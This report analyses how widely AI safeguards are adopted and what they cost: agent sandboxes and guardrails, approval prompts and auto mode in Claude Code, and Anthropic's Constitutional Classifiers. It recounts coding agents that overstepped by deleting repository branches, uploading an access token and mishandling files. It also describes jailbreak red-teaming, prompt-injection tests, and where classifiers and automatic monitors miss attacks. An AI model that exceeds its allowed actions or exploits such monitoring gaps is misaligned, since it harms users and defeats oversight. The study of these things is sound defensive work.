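An AI agent can send emails, edit files and buy things, so a harmful output may become a harmful action before anyone reads it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what 30 widely used agents offered at the end of 2025. It draws on public documents and demonstrations, and each company had four weeks to correct the entries.

The researchers found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents. Eight consumer agents limited what their tools could do, and seven had defences against prompt injection, which includes the indirect attacks described above. Nine of the 30 had a documented sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting the rest of the computer.

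Many of the 13 products for businesses are builder platforms, such as those from Zapier and Salesforce, on which a company assembles its own agents. These platforms generally offer guardrails as optional modules. Seven of the 13 described options for setting up guardrails but no sandbox or other containment. HubSpot's platform is somewhat more protective, because each action by a new agent requires a person's approval unless the customer changes that setting. But agents that start automatically, for instance when a sales record changes, can run in the background without approval.

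Nine agents had no documented guardrails, but the number without any guardrails could be lower. Only four companies sent substantive comments, and a firm may keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping attackers. Staufer and colleagues also deliberately left out protections that belong to the underlying model, and almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which have their own safety training. But the researchers didn't test the agents, so some of the guardrails companies describe may work badly.

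Google's defaults make the optional modules more important. Suppose a business builds an agent on one of these platforms with a recent Gemini model and changes no settings. If the platform leaves content filtering to the customer and hasn't turned on Google's filters, the only protections against a harmful request are the fixed core and the model's own training, even though both Google and the platform offer filters that could be turned on.

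### What the code of open-source agents contains

Researchers can inspect the code of open-source projects as well as the documentation. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 agent projects on GitHub, each with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The researchers searched code, settings, tests and documentation for places where an agent could do damage and for controls that might prevent it.

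In 148 projects, the agent could run commands on the host computer. Of these, 137 (93 percent) contained some form of approval or authorisation control, such as a prompt that asks the user before a command runs. Only 103 (70 percent) contained a sandbox or another way of isolating the agent. The gap was similar for most other dangerous abilities that the researchers compared.

Friction could explain the difference. A project's developers can add an approval prompt with fairly little work, and most of the inconvenience falls on the user who has to answer it. A sandbox takes more engineering and can break features, because an agent sealed off from the computer can't reach files and programs the user wants it to use. This is a guess, though, because Dai and colleagues didn't ask developers about their reasons.

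A control in the code may still not be running. For example, a project can contain a sandbox that its users never enable. In 123 projects, or 78 percent, the researchers found a possible way for an action that is checked when a person is present to go unchecked in another mode, such as an automatic one. They describe these routes as candidates for review and did not confirm that any was a real weakness.

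Few developers seem to have checked whether their controls withstand an attack. Of the 157 projects, 137 had conventional software tests and 95 had tests of safety or security boundaries, but only eight had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. Seeing an approval control work when nobody is trying to get around it gives a deployer little evidence that it would withstand an attack.

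*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examines 70 agent projects as they stood in March 2026 to see which design choices occur together. About 31 percent of the projects (roughly 22) ran the agent's actions in containers, which are sealed packages with their own files and restricted network access. All of these projects also had a policy engine, a component that checks each proposed action against written rules. Of the roughly 48 projects without containers, 23 percent (about 11) had a policy engine.

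Some of the statistics accompanying this comparison can't be right. Wei reports that 89 percent of all projects combine the two features, which is impossible if only 31 percent use containers. Wei also gives a ratio implying that about 29 percent of projects have policy engines, which is fewer than the container projects alone. AI agents helped collect the data, and people rechecked 15 of the 70 projects. The contrast between 100 and 23 percent is large enough that it may well hold up in a recount, but the exact figures deserve caution.

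The contrast, even if real, doesn't show that adopting containers leads developers to write policies, since a project that hopes to sell to banks will probably build both and a hobby project will probably build neither. If the contrast is real, whatever its cause, a user who picks an agent without a container is also less likely to get a policy engine that could stop a bad command before it runs.

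The three studies give very different answers to the question of how many agents are isolated from the computer they run on:

| Study | What counts as isolation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | A sandbox or virtual machine in public documents, among 30 leading products | 30% |
| Dai and colleagues | Any isolation mechanism in the code, among projects that can run commands | 70% |
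| Wei | Any separation, including simply running actions in a separate process | 83% |
| Wei | Containers or a comparably strict sandbox | 38% |

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions of isolation. A separate process keeps a crash from spreading but may still be able to delete the user's files, so the 83 percent includes some weak protection. Products also differ from GitHub projects, where anyone can find a sandbox in the code even if the developers didn't mention it. None of the figures measures how often users run agents with isolation turned on.

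### What practitioners report

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who build software on existing AI models and a survey of 86 more. Seven of the 16 filtered their models' inputs or outputs. One used simple text patterns to remove private details from a model's replies, and another ran Llama Guard on the output. Twice as many (14) described some form of testing, although for some this meant trying a few random questions.

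The survey doesn't show how widespread filtering is, because it didn't ask about it. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, and slightly fewer than half had mentioned filtering. The interviewees may also have been more interested in safety than most, since only 17 of the 667 people contacted through Hugging Face agreed to take part.

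In their survey, Gao and colleagues asked developers what makes it hard to deal with AI failures. 83 percent agreed that a shortage of staff was a challenge, 86 percent pointed to gaps in technical knowledge, and 74 percent to a lack of money and time. Fewer, 64 percent, agreed that protection comes at the expense of performance, and 14 percent disagreed. Setting up a safeguard may therefore be a bigger obstacle for these developers than its effect on the product. But people readily agree with a list of plausible difficulties, and a majority agreed with every item on this one. The researchers did not ask which difficulty had caused anyone to leave out a particular safeguard.

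Developers' efforts to prevent harm also seem to depend on who would be harmed. Respondents tested their systems more often for bad behaviour by the model itself than for misuse by its users, with average scores of 3.22 and 2.94 on a four-point scale. They also rated irresponsible use as the least important of the listed concerns. Yet of the 874 reported AI incidents that the researchers classified, 31 percent involved irresponsible or unintended use and 28 percent involved malicious use (an incident could count as both). The differences in effort are modest. They are consistent with the externality problem, because a model that misbehaves embarrasses its developer, while misuse often harms somebody else. Another explanation is that misuse may be harder to test for.

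Half of the interviewees trusted that other companies had already dealt with safety. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Builder platforms leave guardrails to their customers. If a developer trusts the supplier and the supplier leaves safety to the developer, the product can end up without a filter even though both acted reasonably.

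*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports on interviews with 25 members of security teams at 17 organisations. Nearly all of them named document retrieval as a safeguard, but only one reported using it. The interview method may exaggerate this gap. The researchers asked participants to draw an ideal workflow that used a language model and then suggest protections for it, so many of the suggestions were for systems that didn't exist yet.

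Even so, the interviewees saw their own organisations' lack of readiness as a bigger obstacle to using language models than the models themselves, and a free download does little to make an organisation ready.

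## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on a developer's computer. To fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again, often for dozens of rounds. It runs the same commands a programmer would type, and a wrong one can delete files, damage a database or publish private code.

Dai and colleagues found approval prompts or similar controls in most open-source projects whose agents could run commands, but code can't show how people respond to the prompts. The fullest record of that comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that asking keeps users safe but requires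 a lot of clicking.

Anthropic keeps a log of internal incidents in which the agent went further than anyone wanted while trying to help. In one, it misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

The deployer here is the developer who runs the agent or the administrator who manages a company's settings. A deleted database would usually hurt either of them, so *b*, the value of the protection to the deployer, is fairly large, as it was for sign-in security. Prompts need no setup, so the friction is almost entirely the attention they require. A long task can produce hundreds, and the agent does nothing until somebody answers.

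### How users responded

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, where people get so many requests that they stop reading them.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If only two in 100 proposed commands deserve refusal, a perfectly attentive user approves 98 percent. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they do refuse some requests. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder, and users may reject a plan just to ask for a revision.

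Users' settings are better evidence because they record decisions to stop being asked. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five percent allowed any such command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same in practice. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a standing permission wrote a very broad one. The share with such permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses all the checks.

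Nearly all users started with the prompts because they were on by default, but many did not keep them on. The 97 percent figure also excludes every command that ran without a prompt because the user had granted a standing permission or bypassed prompts for the session.

Independent surveys of developers show more mixed results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible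 use of limited attention if they do it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for any single kind was much lower, from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Care with code didn't carry over to actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often waved some kind of action through, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. (The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many of them suspiciously fast, so the remaining answers deserve some caution too.)

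Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also see more prompts. Since awareness is unlikely to make people careless, something else about these developers probably explains both, and publicity about incidents probably does little to offset it.

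Approval prompts may be partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information, showing a command but not what it would do to the files. Nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble on the same settings, so the count doesn't show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

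### How Microsoft cut its prompts in Windows

Microsoft had the same problem almost 20 years earlier. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which asked for approval before any change that affected the whole system, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. In *User Account Control*, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, published usage figures from customers who had agreed to share their data.

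In Windows Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, and home users with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of prompts. In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one.

The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts then fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, and the share of sessions with a prompt fell from 50 to 33 percent. Some of the decline was due to computers getting older, because people install most of their software when a machine is new. But software companies had also been rewriting programs to remove unnecessary requests for administrator rights. The prompts annoyed their customers, which gave the companies a reason to make these changes.

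People saw fewer prompts after Vista's first major update, but they approved 91 percent of them, slightly more than before. The remaining requests may have been legitimate more often, or people may already have been answering out of habit, a concern Fathi acknowledged.

For Windows 7, Microsoft removed more of the prompts. Windows itself had been causing about 40 percent of them, and a program downloaded with Internet Explorer often produced two warnings in a row. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* lists several kinds of prompt that Windows 7 merged. Vista's protection could only be on or off, so irritated users had to accept every prompt or turn them all off. Windows 7 had four levels, and Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that, by default, it no longer prompted users when they changed Windows settings themselves but still did when a program tried to change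 the computer. Computerworld reported a Microsoft executive's forecast that people would see 29 percent fewer prompts.

Microsoft also rewrote the prompts to show where a file came from and whether its publisher was verified. In tests of the new designs, 83 percent of participants could explain why they were seeing the prompt, up from 13 percent. That is a large improvement, though Microsoft tested its own designs and didn't publish the number of participants. All these figures come from before Windows 7 went on sale, so they don't show whether people who understood the prompts refused more of the bad requests.

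Microsoft kept the person as the judge and asked fewer, clearer questions. Anthropic took most of the questions away from the person.

### From preview to default in five months

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, auto mode, automatically checks actions, blocking risky ones and letting the rest proceed. Anthropic released it as a preview for its Team plan on 24 March 2026, warning that it might add a little cost and delay and would sometimes block harmless actions. It became generally available on 10 July.

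On 7 August Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for the computing the check uses. A week later it made auto mode the default for new sessions on those plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Enterprise customers and those using Claude through an API or another company's cloud still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

That exception lasted only a few weeks. According to its release notes, Anthropic dropped the charge for the remaining customers on 19 September. Soon after 25 September, it made auto mode the default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The default applies only where nobody has chosen a mode. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, still lists manual approval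 as an option and suggests it for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

Auto mode removes most interruptions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents. At that rate, a session with 200 actions would have fewer than one false alarm on average, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job when one occurs. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

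Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. Those customers chose to use it, and busy teams have the most to gain from fewer interruptions, so some may have been submitting more changes before they adopted it.

The effect of the new default depends on how users handled prompts before. Those who had allowed every Python program gain protection, because auto mode suspends such broad permissions while it runs. Those who had read every prompt lose the check their own review provided. Users who had chosen to bypass prompts by default are the least protected, but the change affects them least, because Anthropic keeps a default the user has chosen and at most asks once whether they want to switch. The announcement doesn't report how many of them agreed.

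### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers it hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automatic check.

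The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the automatic check stopped 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the automatic check and a tester to approve every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person who reviews commands as these testers did would have raised the automatic check's rate by barely half a percentage point.

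About 17 percent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5 percent of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of the decline among testers, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who had clicked quickly from the start.

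There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6 percent rate applies to working developers. Anthropic commissioned the study to support a product decision it wanted to make. The testers' own code was not at risk, and someone who knows a project is artificial may reasonably approve a command that would be alarming at work. Salerno and colleagues found that 31 percent of their respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects, and an artificial project matters even less than a personal one. The result also doesn't cover harmless commands, so it has to be read alongside the false alarm rate from Anthropic's separate test.

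*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people stopped a much larger share of bad actions in an experiment with a different design. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged each action separately stopped about 60 percent of those seven, while an automatic reviewer stopped about 54 percent. The participants' task was easier in some respects, because they saw few requests, all in plain language, more than a third of the requests were out of bounds, and they had nothing to do but supervise. The two human rates aren't directly comparable, since Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers also judged different kinds of action. But the experiment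 shows that people can refuse a large share of bad requests under some conditions, and the 13.6 percent describes only one set of conditions.

The 89 percent catch rate is easier to believe because an earlier test gave a similar result. In March, Anthropic tried the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the check missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been from 9 to 30 percent, which includes the 11 percent missed in the later study. Anthropic also strengthened the check between the two tests.

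Anthropic also brought in two outside firms. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the check on deliberately hostile artificial cases, and the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in material the agent reads could make it do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but the test could show almost nothing about what auto mode adds, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09 percent of attempts on average even with permission checks bypassed.

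The developer and blogger Simon Willison took a similar view of the evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepted that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he pointed to the 11 percent that the check missed and wanted more independent confirmation.

### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

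These were real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Two of the customers Vorwerck describes switch out of auto mode for particular work. One, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, does so when changing production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many users do this, manual sessions include more work where mistakes are serious, so they would look worse even if both modes were equally safe.

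The comparison also counts only flagged sessions, so it can mislead if the two modes are flagged at different rates. An agent left alone for hours does more that might be flagged. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions but 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, the reported shares would mean 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 under manual approval and 0.72 in auto mode, reversing the result. These flagging rates are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones. The comparison is consistent with the claim that auto mode is safer but adds little to the experiment. Moving a random half of accounts to the new default a month before the others would have been far more informative.

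The case for auto mode still seems good for typical users. The settings show that many had given up on the prompts, and real developers would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to close the 75-percentage-point gap found in the experiment.

### Where a careful person still helps

In March Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully approves every action. It has never recommended auto mode's check as a substitute for careful review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advised users to review those changes themselves when it made auto mode the default in August.

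A person can know things that an automatic check may not take into account, such as which of two similarly named databases holds the customers' orders. Confusing the two can do serious and sometimes permanent damage, so it is worth taking a minute to read the command. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to ask them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The Gusto engineer verifies each action by hand in such sessions and told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

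Careful review works best when combined with the automatic check. A developer who caught 80 percent of dangerous commands, about six times the testers' rate, would still miss 20 percent, while the check alone missed 11 percent. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would miss about 2 percent. The real figure would probably be higher, because some commands get past both. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed.

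In Claude Code, a team can require a person's approval for certain actions, even in auto mode. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve messages to other people. In contrast, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automatic reviewer that gives users little or no control.

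People may not hold to the rules they write. Yan let one group of participants decide in advance what the agent could never do, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they mostly said yes. This group stopped only about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the request, a smaller share than participants who had set no rules.

Developers don't necessarily review actions more carefully when the stakes are high, either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. Limiting prompts to a few important actions should make each one easier to take seriously, but this may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session.

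## Jailbreak classifiers: lowering the price of a strong safeguard

Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's main defence against the most dangerous ones is Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Screening every conversation takes a lot of computing power, and the classifiers sometimes refuse harmless requests.

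Anthropic has published figures for three versions of its jailbreak classifiers. The prototype was very hard to break but refused far too many requests. The 2025 version was usable but raised computing costs by almost a quarter. The January 2026 version raises them by about 1 percent.

Anthropic both builds and deploys Claude, so it bears the alignment tax itself and its customers install nothing. Nearly all the victims of a chemical weapon would be strangers to Anthropic, so *e*, the harm others are spared, could be enormous even if the classifiers never earn Anthropic anything.

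### What the classifiers do

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what Claude may and may not help with. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not. Anthropic turns the list into a working filter in four steps:

1. Researchers write the permitted and forbidden categories.
2. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and rephrases them, and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks.
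3. The researchers train classifiers on these samples, mixed with ordinary harmless conversations.
4. One classifier checks each request. A second scores Claude's answer while Claude is still writing it, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

To cover a new danger, the researchers change the list and generate new samples.

The classifiers mainly target *universal* jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so getting one answer past the classifiers isn't much use.

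### A prototype that refused 44 percent of traffic

For the prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers guarded. They invited 405 people to break the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports drew answers to all ten of the forbidden questions they were given with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

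The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refused everything would have done even better in the test, so the test result means little without the refusal rate. The prototype was expensive to run as well, because a second model of the same size had to read everything the first one read. This probably nearly doubled the computing bill. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, concedes that such a system "might not be practical to deploy".

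### The 2025 version

Sharma and colleagues then rebuilt the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They greatly expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, adding the new classifiers to Claude raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked from 14 percent to more than 95 percent.

Adding the classifiers raised computing costs by an estimated 23.7 percent, based on Anthropic's list prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. Prompts in that sample averaged about 19,300 tokens (words or parts of words) and answers about 600, so most of the extra cost came from processing long prompts a second time.

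Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few for the rise to be statistically significant. The 0.38-point figure also applies only to classifiers for chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the system wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

People who work in chemistry had questions refused or blocked more often than the average user. Claude refused 3.6 percent of chemistry questions from real chatbot users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. The classifiers also blocked 26 percent of the chemistry questions in a difficult science exam for AI models, but only 1.5 percent of those in an easier one.

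In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version that covered chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have repaired weaknesses as they appeared. The prototype had withstood its own test, but that test used different questions and rules, so the two results don't show that the cheaper version was weaker.

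### How the cost fell in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three successors to the 2025 design. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a tester found a method that made the guarded model answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
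|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The first change was to add an exchange classifier, which reads each question and answer together. In the 2025 design, the classifier that checked Claude's answers didn't have access to the questions, and an answer can look harmless until it is read next to the question. The change halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it raised the cost by 50% because a Haiku-sized model now did work that a smaller model had done before.

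The second change was to stop sending everything to the expensive classifier. A cheaper one, about a third of the size, screens all traffic and passes on the roughly 10 percent that it finds suspicious. It never refuses anything by itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone. If a student asks about nerve agents for a history essay, the first check may flag the question, but the second can still let it through. The cost of such a cascade is

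total cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

If the second check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the total is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first check accounts for 77 percent of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Part of the saving came from building the main classifier from a newer model and running it more efficiently, which had already cut its compute to about a third before the cascade was added.

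The first check now used the most compute, so the third change replaced it with a linear probe. As Claude reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how dangerous the exchange looks. Claude already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an illustration with Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The score is a moving average over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word is less likely to set off the probe.

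The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the final decision uses a weighted average of both scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and in tests on recorded jailbreaks the combination let fewer through than either did alone.

The compute figures are consistent with one another. In the two-stage cascade, the second check handled 10 percent of traffic and used 23 percent of the compute, or about 6.4 of the 27.8 units in the table. At that rate, handling 5.5 percent would use about 3.5 units, which is the final system's total.

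### Whether the cheap version is as strong

If the lightweight first check in a cascade passes a harmful request, the request never reaches the better classifier. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the main model. But it warned that nobody had yet attacked the probes directly, and that they might be easier to fool than the figures suggested.

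Testers attacked the finished 2026 system, including its probe. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

One vulnerability is too few to give a precise rate. If the final system were only as strong as the two-stage cascade, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time. Even at the 2025 design's rate, that would happen about 12 percent of the time. The pooled results are better evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against the three newer designs, and 13 in 695,000 against the 2025 design. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break as a group, but these figures aren't enough to rank them individually. The prizes and half of the questions also changed between rounds of testing.

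Paid volunteers don't find every jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Still, nothing in the published tests suggests that Anthropic weakened the safeguard to reduce its overhead.

### Why the percentages disagree

The 2026 paper's headline 40-fold cut in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive design in the table. Compared with the 2025 design, the final system uses about 29 times less computation.

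Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's cost at roughly 1 percent of the cost of running the guarded model, the figure to compare with 23.7 percent. Since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent, the two papers roughly agree. The match can't be exact, because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design with different component models. For its 1 percent figure, Anthropic also assumes the traffic of Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model in mid-2025. If the guarded model were smaller, the same second classifier would make up a larger share of the cost.

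The refusal figures are harder to reconcile. The 2025 paper reports 0.38 percent, while the 2026 paper's table gives 0.073 percent for what it calls the last generation. Several differences between the measurements help to explain the gap:

- Sample: the 0.38 comes from 5,000 conversations and could be far off by chance. The later figures come from at least a week of production traffic.
- Scope: the first system covered chemical weapons, and the rebuilt one covered all four kinds.
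- Thresholds: Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt system to refuse only 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues had allowed up to 0.5 percentage points more refusals on longer conversations from the same collection, and up to 5 percent on single questions.

Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. In the 2026 table, it fell from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, a drop of about 32 percent, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The smaller improvement is more credible because it compares more similar measurements. The 0.05 percent also includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the false positive rate should be somewhat lower.

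### What a deployer would pay

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on the computing that runs its models, and that the 2025 design adds 23.7 percent, as Sharma and colleagues estimated. The table's relative costs then give these bills:

| Design | Extra computing per year |
|---|---|
| 2025 design | $2,370,000 |
| Exchange classifier | $3,555,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | $659,000 |
| Final system | $83,000 (or $100,000 at Anthropic's 1 percent) |

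A company that valued the protection at $500,000 a year would reject the 2025 design but accept the final one, while a company that valued it at $20,000 would reject both. The price cut changes the decision only for deployers whose *b* is between about $100,000 and $2.4 million.

These sums exclude the cost of writing the rules and of training, testing and updating the classifiers. Anthropic paid $95,000 to the prototype's testers alone. A company with an annual computing bill of $100,000 would pay about $1,000 a year to run the final system, but building it would cost far more. The probe also needs access to the model's activations. A company that runs a downloaded model has this access, but one that rents a model over the internet generally doesn't and depends on whatever the developer installs.

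### Whether the price had held Anthropic back

Cunningham and colleagues write that the computing overhead and refusals of the 2025 version "limited the deployment viability of their system". Sharma and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later paper, had presented the same two figures as evidence that the classifiers "maintain deployment viability". The figures may have looked worse once a more efficient design existed. Cunningham and colleagues also cite overhead and refusals together, so their remark doesn't show which mattered more.

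Anthropic had deployed the classifiers well before the version that used less compute was ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced in May 2025 that they were guarding Claude Opus 4, with "moderate compute overhead". Anthropic's policy required stronger protections before it released a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. It hadn't established that Opus 4 was that capable, but installed the classifiers as a precaution.

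At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, stayed under the lower level of protection. Anthropic said it treated the two models differently because Sonnet 4 hadn't come close to the danger threshold in its tests, though cost may have limited how widely it used the classifiers. The 2026 paper gives a production refusal rate for the exchange classifier, so Anthropic seems to have run even its most expensive design on real traffic, at least as a trial.

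For Anthropic, then, *b* was already greater than *c* at the 2025 overhead. The remark is informed testimony that lower overhead made the classifiers easier to use, but it doesn't show that a reluctant developer would have adopted them for the same reason. A company that rejected the 2025 version because of its overhead and then installed the 2026 version would be much better evidence.

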